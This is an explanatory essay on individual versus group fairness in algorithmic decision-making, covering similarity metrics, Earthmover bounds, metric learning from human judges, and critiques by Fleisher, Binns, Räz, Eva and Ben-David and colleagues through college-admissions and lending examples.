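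The college assumed parity between $S$ and $T$ when it chose the rank metric. Any two groups of five have the same ranks, whatever their scores, and using percentiles has the same effect for groups of different sizes, so parity under this metric is not evidence about the applicants. The assumption covers only $S$ and $T$, because ranking people within racial groups does not reduce the distance between men and women.

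Unlike adding a fixed number of points to every score in $S$, the rank metric also changes distances within groups. The two lowest scorers in $S$ are 0.05 apart by score but 0.25 apart by rank, so the rank metric lets the college treat them much more differently.

A college can also mix the two metrics by giving each applicant a position that is the average of their score divided by 100 and their rank on a scale from 0 to 1. The Earthmover distance is then 0.08, and the two applicants with 50 points are 0.25 apart. More generally, a weight of $w$ on rank gives a worst-case bias of $0.16(1-w)$, so the college can choose any limit on bias between 0 and 0.16.

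Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, use ranks within groups when people from different groups are hard to compare. In one of their examples, academic hiring, successful researchers in programming languages typically have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning, so a recruiter might consider two people equally deserving if they rank equally high in their own fields. The method links people in the same quantile of their groups and trains a model to represent linked people similarly. It needs links for only a sample of people.

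They tested the approach on simulated graduate admissions, with links based on about 5,500 sampled pairs. One group had inflated scores for features such as test results and application essays, but both groups were equally able to finish the degree. The method predicted success at nearly equal rates in the two groups, and more accurately than the competing methods. This result is expected because the simulation was designed to make the assumption behind the links true. If the score differences had reflected real differences in ability, the same links would have matched people of unequal ability.

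### Who sets the metric

Dwork and colleagues say that the metric should ideally reflect who is truly similar for the task. Where this is unknown, they would use the best approximation society can agree on. They expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and they leave it open to continual refinement. Lenders and colleges already rely on something like a metric when they use credit scores or admissions formulas.

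The method of Dwork et al. works the same way if a regulator deliberately adjusts the metric to correct for unequal opportunity. They suggest bringing the strongest members of the two groups close together, and the rank metric extends this idea to everyone. Publishing such a metric would show how the regulator compares people, but not why. One regulator might choose the rank metric because the test is biased, and another because the groups had unequal schooling.

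Dwork and colleagues think that machine learning can help construct distances within a group, but that comparisons across groups may require human insight. One of their proposals is to build a metric for $T$ first and then assign each member of $S$ to a comparable position in $T$. These assignments determine the Earthmover distance. In the example, the distance between the groups stays at 0.16 if experts match people by score and falls to 0 if they match them by rank.

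### Whether observed differences are real

The choice between the two metrics depends partly on whether the test measures what the college cares about. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish three spaces that people often conflate when discussing fairness. The construct space contains the qualities the decision should depend on, such as an applicant's potential, and the true distances between people. The observed space contains what the college can measure, such as test scores. The decision space contains the outcomes.

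Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so a fair procedure needs an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two:

- **"What you see is what you get."** Distances between people in the observed space differ from the true distances by at most a small amount, such as 0.01.
- **"We're all equal."** In the construct space, the Earthmover distance between any two groups is small.

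People who reject the first assumption often suspect structural bias, where measurement distorts distances between groups more than distances within them. For example, a test may contain questions that disadvantage one group.

A college that trusts the test will use the raw-score metric. It can regard a gap in admission rates of up to 0.16 as consistent with fairness, and it will object to the rank metric because people who score 50, whom it considers equally able, may get different chances of admission. A college that believes the groups are equally able, and that the test ranks people correctly within each group, will use the rank metric. It will regard unequal admission rates as a sign that bias in the test has affected its decisions.

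Both colleges can be using the wrong metric. Suppose the test scores everyone in $S$ 10 points too low, but the groups also differ in ability. The corrected scores in $S$ are 50, 55, 60, 70 and 90, and the true Earthmover distance is 0.06. The raw-score metric allows a gap of 0.16 where 0.06 would be right, and the rank metric allows none. Friedler and colleagues point out that structural bias can exist alongside real differences between groups, and that equalising outcomes would then discriminate against the group that is better at the task.

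"We're all equal" can also be a moral position. A college may accept that the groups differ in achievement but decide to ignore the difference because it comes from circumstances outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of the local school. Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer, who asks at what point in a person's life society should equalize opportunities. Research on test bias can settle whether the scores are accurate, but not whether a college should hold applicants responsible for the effects of a bad school.

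If $d$ is the true distance in the construct space, "we're all equal" is the condition that makes the gap in the theorem small. Friedler and colleagues therefore say that individual fairness implies parity only when something like both assumptions holds, a case they call unusual. "What you see is what you get" makes the metric knowable, and "we're all equal" puts the groups close together.

They also prove that a group criterion prevents discrimination if "we're all equal" is true. They measure discrimination as the distortion between groups divided by the distortion within them. If the groups are within $\epsilon$ of each other in the construct space and within $\epsilon'$ in the decisions, this ratio is at most $\max(\epsilon,\epsilon')/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the size of a random shift they add to avoid dividing by zero. The bound is small only if $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ are both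 much smaller than $\delta$. If all three are 0.01, for example, the bound is 1.

Friedler and colleagues conclude that the two assumptions require different procedures, because individual fairness produces discrimination under structural bias and group fairness is unfair when the observations are accurate. This conflict is stronger than the one in the theorem because they define individual fairness more strictly. Their definition requires a procedure to approximately preserve all distances, so it has to treat people who are far apart differently, which the Lipschitz condition does not require.

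Checking parity in the final decision also answers the self-fulfilling prophecy, one of the three cases against parity. The firm interviews both groups at the same rate but hires them at different rates, so an auditor who examines hiring will detect the discrimination.

### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher argues that the principle of treating similar people similarly cannot define fairness, because someone must first make a moral judgement about which similarities matter. In one of his examples, a university learns from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and this preference predicts success accurately because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. In another, a university adds points to Black applicants' test scores to correct for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each university can construct a metric under which it treats similar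 people similarly, and only a moral judgement distinguishes the two cases.

Every classifier is individually fair under the metric that defines the distance between two people as the difference in how the classifier treats them. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (2020) looks for the smallest metric, within a chosen family, under which a given model is individually fair. For a linear model, this metric adds up the differences between two people's features, each weighted by the size of its coefficient. If people who differ only in race are at distance 0, the model does not use race directly, though it may still use features that reveal race.

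The most convincing reply accepts that the moral judgements come first. The metric collects them in one place, and the Lipschitz condition applies them consistently to every pair of people. Fleisher finds this role promising but notes that individual fairness can then no longer claim to define fairness. This matters little for Dwork and colleagues, who ask society to supply the metric. Once a college publishes its metric, critics can dispute specific judgements in it, such as a distance of 0.5 between two applicants with 50 points.

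Another objection is that similar treatment can be bad for everyone. A college that rejects all its applicants treats them alike, but those who would have done well can reasonably call this unfair. Defendants can reasonably say the same if a court's software raises everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason. Fleisher thinks "unfair" is the right word for these complaints, though one could reply that the injustice is of some other kind.

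The framework partly guards against universal rejection, because Dwork and colleagues choose the fair classifier with the lowest loss, and rejecting everyone increases the loss for a college that wants good students. Friedler and colleagues rule out universal rejection directly by requiring that every possible decision goes to someone, but a college could meet this requirement by admitting a single applicant. Neither safeguard protects people from a decision-maker who gains by treating everyone badly. The objection therefore shows that individual fairness is not a complete definition of fairness, but it gives no reason to prefer parity or equalized odds, since universal rejection satisfies both.

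Fleisher also argues that some values have no common measure, so no number can express how similar two people are. For example, Bridget and Claire have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT, a US admissions test. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee cannot decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, which improves her application, but the committee still cannot decide. If indecision means that two people are equally far from an ideal applicant, Alice, then Bridget's distance from Alice equals Claire's both before and after the retake. This is a contradiction, because the higher score moved Claire closer to Alice.

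The weak step is treating indecision as equal distance. A similarity metric does not have to rank people. Dwork and colleagues note that a credit score looks like a measure of quality because it has one dimension, but that this interpretation is no longer clear when a metric combines several attributes. Bridget and Claire can be far apart because their strengths differ, and the Lipschitz condition then leaves the committee free to favour either or neither. This avoids the contradiction, but someone still has to decide how far apart charity work and a science prize are. If reasonable estimates range from 0.1 to 0.3, a cautious regulator can use 0.1, because a classifier that meets the Lipschitz condition at the smallest distance also meets it at the larger ones.

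The remaining objection is that the people who supply the distances may share a bias. Averaging many judgements reduces random errors but not a shared bias. If experts overstate every distance between a member of $S$ and a member of $T$ by 0.1, the Earthmover distance in the example rises from 0.16 to 0.26, and the permitted gap rises with it.

Fleisher knew of no work on learned metrics that explicitly addressed implicit bias, but *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) had outlined a way to check for bias. The system asks an expert whether a sensitive attribute such as race should affect a particular comparison. If the expert says no, other experts judge the same people with that information removed or changed, and a different result suggests bias. Comparing people only within their own group, as Lahoti and colleagues do, also prevents prejudice against the whole group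 from affecting the ranking, but it assumes that equal ranks deserve equal treatment. Fleisher recommends using group criteria alongside the metric, since an unexpected gap between groups can reveal a bias that no single comparison shows.

### Learning a metric from people

Ilvento starts from the idea that a fair-minded person with knowledge of the task can often recognise similarity without being able to write down a formula for it. Such a person, called an arbiter, answers two kinds of question. "Is Ann more similar to Ben or to Claire?" is fairly easy. "How far apart are Ann and Ben, as a number?" is hard to answer consistently, so the method asks it as rarely as possible:

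1. Choose one person $r$ as a reference and use the easy questions to sort everyone else by their distance from $r$.
2. Ask for the numerical distances from $r$ to the first and last people in the sorted list. If these differ by more than a tolerance $\alpha$, split the list in half and repeat for each half. Otherwise, give everyone in that part of the list the distance of its first member.
3. Estimate the distance between any two people $x$ and $y$ as $|d(r,x)-d(r,y)|$.

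By the triangle inequality, the last expression never exceeds the true distance, so only the rounding in the second step can cause overestimates, and these are at most $\alpha$. Sorting 1,000 people takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, whereas a complete metric would require distances for 499,500 pairs. The number of hard questions grows only with $1/\alpha$ or the logarithm of the number of people, whichever is larger.

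Using only one reference person can hide large differences between other people. In the college example with the raw-score metric, suppose the reference is the applicant with 60 points. The applicants with 40 and 80 points are both 0.2 away, so their estimated distance is 0 when it should be 0.4. Ilvento therefore uses several reference people and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. To extend the metric to new people, the method must also learn from their data whether they are within a given distance of each reference person, and Ilvento assumes this is possible.

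The main results also assume that all arbiters agree. For small disagreements, Ilvento suggests using the smallest distance that any arbiter gives. Large disagreements call for discussion, which may be more productive about two particular applicants than about fairness in general. Ilvento leaves open who should choose the arbiters, but proposes storing each arbiter's metric separately so that a later panel can add or remove one without starting again.

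Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, dispense with the hard questions and allow experts to make mistakes on the easy ones. They assume that the distance has the form

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}K(x-y)}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are lists of two people's features and the matrix $K$ determines how much each feature and combination of features counts. They also assume that an expert judges person $i$ to be closer to $j$ than to $k$ with probability

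$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d^2(i,k)-d^2(i,j))}}$$

The expert picks the closer person 73% of the time if the squared distances differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. The algorithm makes a rough estimate of $K$ from the answers, then improves it step by step. Olson and colleagues prove that, with enough steps, the error in $K$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of people the experts compare.

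They then trained classifiers to be fair under the estimated metric and tested them under the true one. For each person, they searched for a similar person for whom the classifier does much worse, and divided the error for that similar person by the error for the original person. Ratios close to 1 indicate fairness. On two simulated datasets and three real ones, about employment, credit card default and diabetes, the average ratios were between 0.996 and 1.007, and the results under the two metrics differed by at most 0.6%.

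Olson and colleagues generated the true metric at random and simulated the experts' answers, even for the real datasets. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can recover a metric when its assumptions hold, but not that people's judgements fit those assumptions or are free of shared bias. The number of answers is also a practical problem. The simulated datasets had 120 people each, and including every possible triplet with probability one half gives about 840,000 answers per dataset.

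Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the metric. In this model, the unit of distance comes from how reliably experts tell people apart, which need not be related to how differently a college should treat them, so someone still has to choose the Lipschitz constant $L$.

### What an error in the metric does

Suppose an estimated metric $\hat d$ never exceeds the true metric $d$ by more than $\alpha$. A classifier that is individually fair under $\hat d$ then satisfies the Lipschitz condition for $d$ with a slack of $\alpha$, which adds at most $\alpha$ to the Earthmover bound. A data owner who knows $\alpha$ can remove this slack by subtracting $\alpha$ from every estimate and replacing negative results with 0, as Ilvento suggests.

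The increase depends only on the average overestimate among the pairs in an optimal coupling. In the college example, these pairs join members of $S$ to members of $T$, so errors in the distances within either group don't change the bound. Ilvento similarly warns that many small errors that separate one group from everyone else can be more useful to someone who wants to discriminate than a few large, scattered errors. When the errors are scattered, accurate distances to other people still limit how differently a classifier can treat the group.

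A small error in the matrix $K$ can cause a larger error in the distances. If the estimated matrix is off by at most $\eta$ in the usual matrix norm, then

$$\hat d(x,y)\le d(x,y)+\sqrt{\eta}\,\|x-y\|$$

Two people who deserve identical treatment may be 1 apart in the raw data because of irrelevant features. With $\eta=0.01$, their estimated distance can be 0.1. If $S$ and $T$ differ only in such features, the limit on the gap can rise from 0 to 0.1. Halving this error requires an estimate of $K$ that is four times as accurate.

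A metric that underestimates distances preserves the protection but makes the decision-maker ignore differences that matter. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) shows this effect in an audit of simulated models with two features, only the second of which is a legitimate basis for decisions. When the metric was slightly wrong about which differences to ignore, the audit began to reject models that relied heavily on the second feature. The models it identified as fair were still those that gave no weight to the first.

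## Whether the two kinds of fairness rest on different principles

A college that chooses a similarity metric has already decided whether to trust its test scores and what applicants deserve. Individual and group fairness may therefore express the same moral judgement rather than separate principles. Much technical work treats them as conflicting, and Benítez-Peña and colleagues review the trade-offs between them.

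### One judgement, two measures

Suppose an employer's hiring model tends to score men higher than women, so the employer adjusts it to invite men and women to interviews at more equal rates. A man who loses his interview complains that the employer invited women with very similar qualifications. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that this apparent conflict is really a disagreement about why men scored higher. If women face obstacles that hold their scores down, the women with interviews are better candidates than their scores suggest, and the man is wrong to call them similar to him. If the difference comes only from people's own choices, his complaint is sound, but then the employer had no reason to adjust the model.

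People usually associate individual fairness with consistency, Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike. They associate group fairness with egalitarianism, particularly the view that nobody should be worse off because of circumstances beyond their control. Binns thinks each measure can serve both principles. A similarity metric can be egalitarian, for example by counting an applicant who took an exam in a second language as more qualified than a native speaker with the same mark. Consistency doesn't determine which features to compare, so it gives no reason to prefer raw marks to adjusted ones.

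Binns matches each explanation of a disparity with one measure of each kind:

| Assumed cause of the disparity | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Metric on the raw data | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

On this account, conflicts arise between different explanations of the disparity. Two group measures can conflict, as equal calibration and equal false positive rates did in the dispute over COMPAS. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay their loans, and equal calibration requires the score to be equally well calibrated in both groups. Two metrics can also conflict, as raw scores and ranks do in the college example.

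The pairs in the table are only loosely matched, however. Suppose 30% of $S$ and 60% of $T$ would repay, and a lender gives everyone in $S$ a score of 0.3 and everyone in $T$ a score of 0.6. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but applicants from different groups with identical records get scores 0.3 apart, which violates individual fairness under a metric on the raw data. Binns considers it unlikely that a calibrated model would give identical records different scores, but calibration doesn't prevent it. The other pair is also loosely matched, because adding points to one group's test scores produces parity only if the two distributions then match.

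The Earthmover theorem provides a more exact match, because it determines how close to parity every individually fair classifier must be for any metric. It also covers mixed explanations, which the table leaves out. In the earlier college example, where the test underrates $S$ by 10 points and the groups also differ in ability, the corrected metric allows a gap of 0.06.

The guarantee holds only from individual fairness to group parity, since parity doesn't protect individuals within a group. Binns is right that the two measures need not rest on different values, but a regulator who has chosen those values must still decide how much protection to require.

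### Treating people as individuals

A defender of individual fairness could answer that, unlike group fairness, it expresses the principle that decision-makers should judge people on their own merits and not as members of a category. German legal scholars call this *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case. Binns replies that individual fairness doesn't achieve this either. A model gives everyone with the same recorded features the same chances, based on earlier people with those features. In effect it sorts people into very small groups, one for each point in the metric space. An official who considers the whole case, by contrast, can take account of a fact that nobody thought to record.

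Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, disputes this with an extreme case. Suppose the data include, say, everyone's fingerprints or complete DNA sequence, so that no two people have the same record. The discrete metric, which puts any two people with different records at distance 1, then allows every possible classifier. Räz concludes that individual fairness then becomes individualised justice, since everybody has some feature that could justify treating them differently from everyone else.

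Under this metric, the theorem gives little protection. If $S$ and $T$ have no members in common, every pair in a coupling of them is at distance 1, so the Earthmover distance between the groups is 1 and a lender can approve all of $S$ and deny all of $T$. The metric limits the gap in approval rates only for groups that share members. If two groups of equal size have 40% of their members in common, those people can be paired with themselves at distance 0, and the gap can be at most 0.6. Even this limit holds only because a lender can't give the same person two different approval chances.

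Less extreme metrics have a milder version of the problem. Räz notes that its severity depends on how much weight a metric puts on features that identify individuals. If these features alone keep any two people at least 0.2 apart, then groups with no members in common are also at least 0.2 apart, and some individually fair classifier produces a gap of at least 0.2 between them.

The extreme case, the discrete metric, is an unconvincing reply to Binns. Under that metric individual fairness requires nothing, so a lender may study each applicant's circumstances or reject a whole postcode without opening a file. Individualised justice forbids the second. If a metric puts two people less than 1 apart, the treatment of one limits the treatment of the other, which is the kind of generalisation Binns describes.

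Räz also considers a metric that needs no judgement about which features matter. Two people are at distance 0 if they have the same probability of, say, repaying a loan, and at distance 1 otherwise. With detailed data, hardly any two people have exactly the same probability. Applicants with repayment chances of 0.701 and 0.702 would be at distance 1, so this metric also rules out very little.

### Base rates in place of a metric

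Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, accepts that similar subjects should receive similar treatment, but argues that only groups can be compared in a principled way. One example is an algorithm that predicts who will like the next James Bond film. To apply the Lipschitz condition here, someone has to say which people are similar in the relevant sense.

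One option is to have a second algorithm find the features that best predict the answer. But the second algorithm should be fair too. Checking it with the Lipschitz condition requires another metric, which leads to a regress. If some other test is good enough for the second algorithm, it is unclear why the first one needs the Lipschitz condition. Without any test, we can only assume that the metric is fair.

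Even if fairness were not a concern, the choice of metric would be arbitrary, because equally accurate models can rely on different features (the Rashomon effect), and each leads to a different metric. Dwork and colleagues suggested taking into account how people wish to be compared. Eva imagines a member of an ethnic minority who is optimistic about race relations and picks a metric that ignores racial bias. It would be strange to call the algorithm fair just because this person chose that metric. Eva also repeats Fleisher's objections to using human judges, which concern shared bias and prior moral judgements.

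Eva's alternative starts from a general condition on groups. Let $h(x)$ be a risk score between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that person $x$ has some property. The group-level Lipschitz condition requires, for any two protected groups,

$$D(S,T)\le d(S,T)$$

where $D$ measures how different the groups' scores are and $d$ how different the groups themselves are. Eva measures $D$ by the difference between the average scores $\bar h_S$ and $\bar h_T$, and $d$ by the difference between the base rates $b_S$ and $b_T$. The condition then becomes

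$$|\bar h_S-\bar h_T|\le|b_S-b_T|$$

Base rate tracking is stricter and requires the two differences to be equal. If 30% of $S$ and 60% of $T$ would repay, the average scores must differ by 0.3. A gap of 0.4 exaggerates the difference between the groups, and a gap of 0.2 understates it. Eva thinks understatement can be just as unfair, for example if women reoffend much less often than men but a court's algorithm gives both similar risk scores. The Lipschitz condition never rules out understatement, because it always permits equal treatment.

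Counting base rates is easier than constructing a metric, but someone still has to choose what to count. In an example from Binns, bank clerks are more lenient with men who pay late, so men's records look better than women's. Base rate tracking would require the scores to reproduce this difference. Eva answers that a statistical criterion should be used to assess the predictions, not the data behind them, and that a lender can still favour the disadvantaged group when it acts on the scores. This is consistent, but the lender still has to make the moral judgement at that later stage.

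The regress affects only metrics that come entirely from a predictive algorithm, and Dwork and colleagues did not propose such a metric. The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer because reasonable people can approve very different metrics.

### Two limits on the same gap

The Earthmover theorem implies that every individually fair classifier satisfies the group-level Lipschitz condition for all pairs of groups when $d(S,T)$ is the Earthmover distance. The Earthmover bound and Eva's limit are therefore two versions of one condition that differ in how they measure the distance between groups.

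To compare them, let $q(x)$ be the true probability that $x$ will repay, so that a group's base rate is the average of $q$ over its members. Suppose the metric never puts two people closer together than the difference between their repayment chances:

$$|q(x)-q(y)|\le d(x,y)$$

Then $q$ satisfies the Lipschitz condition, and the coupling proof gives

$$|b_S-b_T|\le d_{EM}(S,T)$$

Under such a metric, Eva's limit is always at least as strict as the Earthmover bound and can be much stricter. Suppose everyone in $S$ has a 0.5 chance of repaying, while half of $T$ has a 0.2 chance and the other half 0.8. Let the distance between two people be the difference in their chances. Both base rates are 50%, so Eva's limit is 0. But everyone in $S$ is 0.3 away from everyone in $T$, so the Earthmover distance is 0.3. A cautious lender might give the safest applicants a 0.3 chance of approval and reject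 everyone else. This policy is individually fair, but it approves 15% of $T$ and nobody in $S$.

The order reverses if the metric corrects for biased records. Binns calculates a gap of 11 percentage points between women's and men's repayment labels in a German credit dataset. Suppose that the records show 60% of women and 71% of men repaying, that the lenient clerks explain the whole difference, and that men's and women's finances are otherwise distributed identically. If a regulator sets the distance between people with the same finances to 0, the Earthmover distance between the groups is also 0.

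| Population | Eva's limit | Earthmover bound |
|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates, but more variation in $T$ | 0 | 0.3 |
| Equal finances, but biased repayment records | 0.11 | 0 |

In the second population, full base rate tracking requires a gap of 0.11 and the Lipschitz condition allows none, so no score can satisfy both. The two criteria reflect different views about the records, which is the kind of conflict Binns describes.

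Eva says that individuals are statistically "essentially atomic" because a single person has no base rate. But Eva's definition also allows expected base rates, and one person's expected base rate is $q(x)$. For two groups of one person each, Eva's limit becomes the Lipschitz condition with $|q(x)-q(y)|$ as the metric. Groups and individuals therefore differ mainly in how their rates are measured. A lender can estimate a group's repayment rate by counting, but must use a model to estimate an individual's chance of repaying, and equally accurate models may give different estimates.

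### Swaps, pooling and folds

Eva concedes that base rate tracking misses unfairness within a group. Suppose $S$ and $T$ each have 50 strong applicants, who repay 80% of the time, and 50 weak ones, who repay 20% of the time. Accurate scores are 0.8 and 0.2. If a lender swaps the scores of one strong and one weak member of $S$, the group's average is still 0.5, so base rate tracking still holds. The Lipschitz condition fails if the metric puts strong applicants close together, because one of them now scores 0.6 below the others. A lender could use such swaps to set up the self-fulfilling prophecy.

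Eva has three replies:

- The Lipschitz condition detects the swap only if someone has already solved the problem of choosing a metric.
- The swap wrongs the strong applicant but not $S$ as a group, whose members do no worse overall. If the lender wants to damage the group's record, the injustice lies in that intention, which no statistic can reveal.
- Other group criteria, such as equal error rates or calibration within each group, detect large numbers of swaps.

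The point about metrics is weaker here than in the film example. A regulator who objects to this swap only has to agree that two strong applicants are alike, and doesn't need a distance for every pair. The reply about groups is correct, but it implies that a person can be treated unfairly in a way that base rate tracking cannot detect, which is the reason for having an individual criterion.

Adding other criteria, such as calibration, can detect the swaps when the lender makes many of them. After 20 swaps in $S$, 30 strong and 20 weak applicants score 0.8, and only 56% of them repay, so calibration fails. But one swap in a group of 10,000 would barely change any group statistic.

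Even without swaps, a lender can give everyone in $S$ a score of 0.5 while scoring $T$ accurately. The average scores match the base rates, and both groups are calibrated, but strong members of $S$ score 0.3 less than strong members of $T$. Comparing error rates would expose this. However, Eva reports that base rate tracking is incompatible with equalized odds in all but trivial settings, so a regulator usually can't require both. Eva leaves open which criteria to combine.

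The Lipschitz condition has a blind spot of its own, because it limits how far apart similar people may end up but not who comes out ahead. Räz exploits this with a folding map, which reverses the scores between two points $t$ and $t'$ and shifts the higher scores down to meet them:

$$\varphi(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x<t\\ 2t-x & \text{if } t\le x\le t'\\ x-2(t'-t) & \text{if } x>t'\end{cases}$$

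With $t=0.4$ and $t'=0.6$, the scores change as follows:

| Original score | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after folding | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Folding the scores, like folding a strip of paper, never moves two points further apart, so if the original scores satisfied the Lipschitz condition, the folded ones do too. But a person who scored 0.6 now ranks below one who scored 0.4.

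Suppose the scores are approval chances and the metric is the difference between two people's original scores. Everyone in $S$ scores 0.6, while half of $T$ scores 0.4 and half 0.8, so both groups average 0.6. After the fold, everyone in $S$ has an approval chance of 0.2 and everyone in $T$ has 0.4. The group averages now differ by 0.2, though the lender has not violated individual fairness.

That gap is also the Earthmover distance between the groups, so no other manipulation that preserves individual fairness could violate parity more. Räz observes that individual fairness protects a group well if its scores are distributed like everyone else's, because a lender who targets that group then hurts the others equally. The Earthmover distance measures how good that protection is.

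A fold is easy to notice because it reverses the order of applicants, and Räz recommends requiring models to preserve that order where it matters. This requirement would not prevent a subtler manipulation that gives everyone between 0.4 and 0.6 a score of 0.4 and lowers all higher scores by 0.2. No applicant overtakes another, but $S$ now averages 0.4 and $T$ averages 0.5. This gap is half as large as the one after the fold. A lender could produce it without any bad intention, for example by sorting applicants into risk bands.

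Räz concludes that statistical parity is a separate requirement and that regulators should combine individual and group criteria. The paper's 2022 preprint also described an ideal called Leibniz fairness, under which someone specifies the right chances for every person after weighing all the moral considerations. This would leave no room for manipulation, but it gives no rule for new applicants, so the whole process would have to be repeated whenever one arrived.

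Binns's claim is about the values behind the measures, so none of this contradicts it. But shared values are not enough reason for a regulator to treat the measures as interchangeable, because each kind misses abuses that the other can detect.

### What counts as proof of unfairness

Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, distinguish the two kinds of fairness by the evidence of a violation. On their view, fairness always involves a comparison between people. Suppose a university rejects an applicant who later graduates with distinction elsewhere. This shows that the university made a mistake, but the complaint of unfairness becomes much stronger if the applicant can point to a friend with lower grades whom the university accepted.

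An individual criterion must also have what they call the finite evidence property, which means that for some fixed number $k$, every violation can be proved from the treatment of at most $k$ people, whoever else is in the population and however the classifier treats them. For the Lipschitz condition, $k$ is 2. If Ann and Ben are 0.10 apart and have approval chances of 0.70 and 0.55, these facts alone prove a violation. Statistical parity has no such number. Even if a lender approves ten people in $T$ and denies ten in $S$, its other decisions could make the groups' rates equal.

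Binns suggests that individual fairness is group fairness with very small groups. The two may serve the same values, but only an individual criterion gives a person grounds for complaint that do not depend on how the classifier treats the rest of the population.

Such a complaint is harder to make against the randomised classifiers of Dwork and colleagues, because applicants learn whether they got a loan but not what their chances were. If Ann gets a loan and Ben doesn't, that doesn't show their chances differed, since this often happens when both have the same chance. To show a difference, Ben would need the probabilities from the data owner.

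A violation of the Lipschitz condition also shows only that two people's treatments differ too much, not who was treated unfairly. Ben-David and colleagues therefore require each set of evidence to identify the mistreated people. If approval is better than denial, Ben is the one who can complain.

They use this to build a measure for groups. In its simplest version, a person scores 1 if some set of evidence shows that the classifier mistreated them, and 0 otherwise. An auditor averages these scores within each group and compares the results. Suppose $S$ and $T$ have ten applicants each, and all 20 are alike for the purpose of the loan. The lender approves three in $S$ and six in $T$ by a fixed rule. Each denied applicant can cite a similar applicant who was approved, so the measure is 0.7 for $S$ and 0.4 for $T$.

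Another version accounts for how easily people can find their evidence by using the probability that a randomly drawn applicant would prove the person's case. Nine of the 20 applicants got the loan, so each denied applicant scores 0.45. The average scores are $0.7\times0.45=0.315$ for $S$ and $0.4\times0.45=0.18$ for $T$.

The two versions can give very different scores. In the earlier example with ten measures per applicant, the lender gives everyone in $T$ a 0.5 chance and everyone in $S$ a 0.6 chance. Each member of $T$ has almost identical potential counterparts in $S$ who are treated better, so the simple version gives $T$ a score of 1 and $S$ a score of 0. This describes the injustice correctly, whereas the other version gives both groups a score of almost 0 because a random draw almost never produces such a counterpart.

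Ben-David and colleagues present their measure as a way to detect structural injustice while identifying the people it harms. It compares how often the groups suffer violations of individual fairness, not how often they get loans, so it does not replace statistical parity. In the lending example with three credit bands, even the classifier with the largest possible gap is individually fair, so there is no evidence against it and both groups score 0. Those scores are right if the metric is right, but if the metric exaggerates the distance between the groups, the measure does not detect the resulting harm.

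Reducing measured unfairness doesn't always help the people treated unfairly. Suppose 100 applicants are all alike and a college admits one of them. By the simple measure, 99% are mistreated. The college can make its decisions fair by rejecting the admitted applicant too, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that this leaves one applicant worse off and nobody better off. A regulator who counts the decisions that need changing would score the college's unfairness at 0.01 and call it nearly fair, while one who counts complaints would score it at 0.99.
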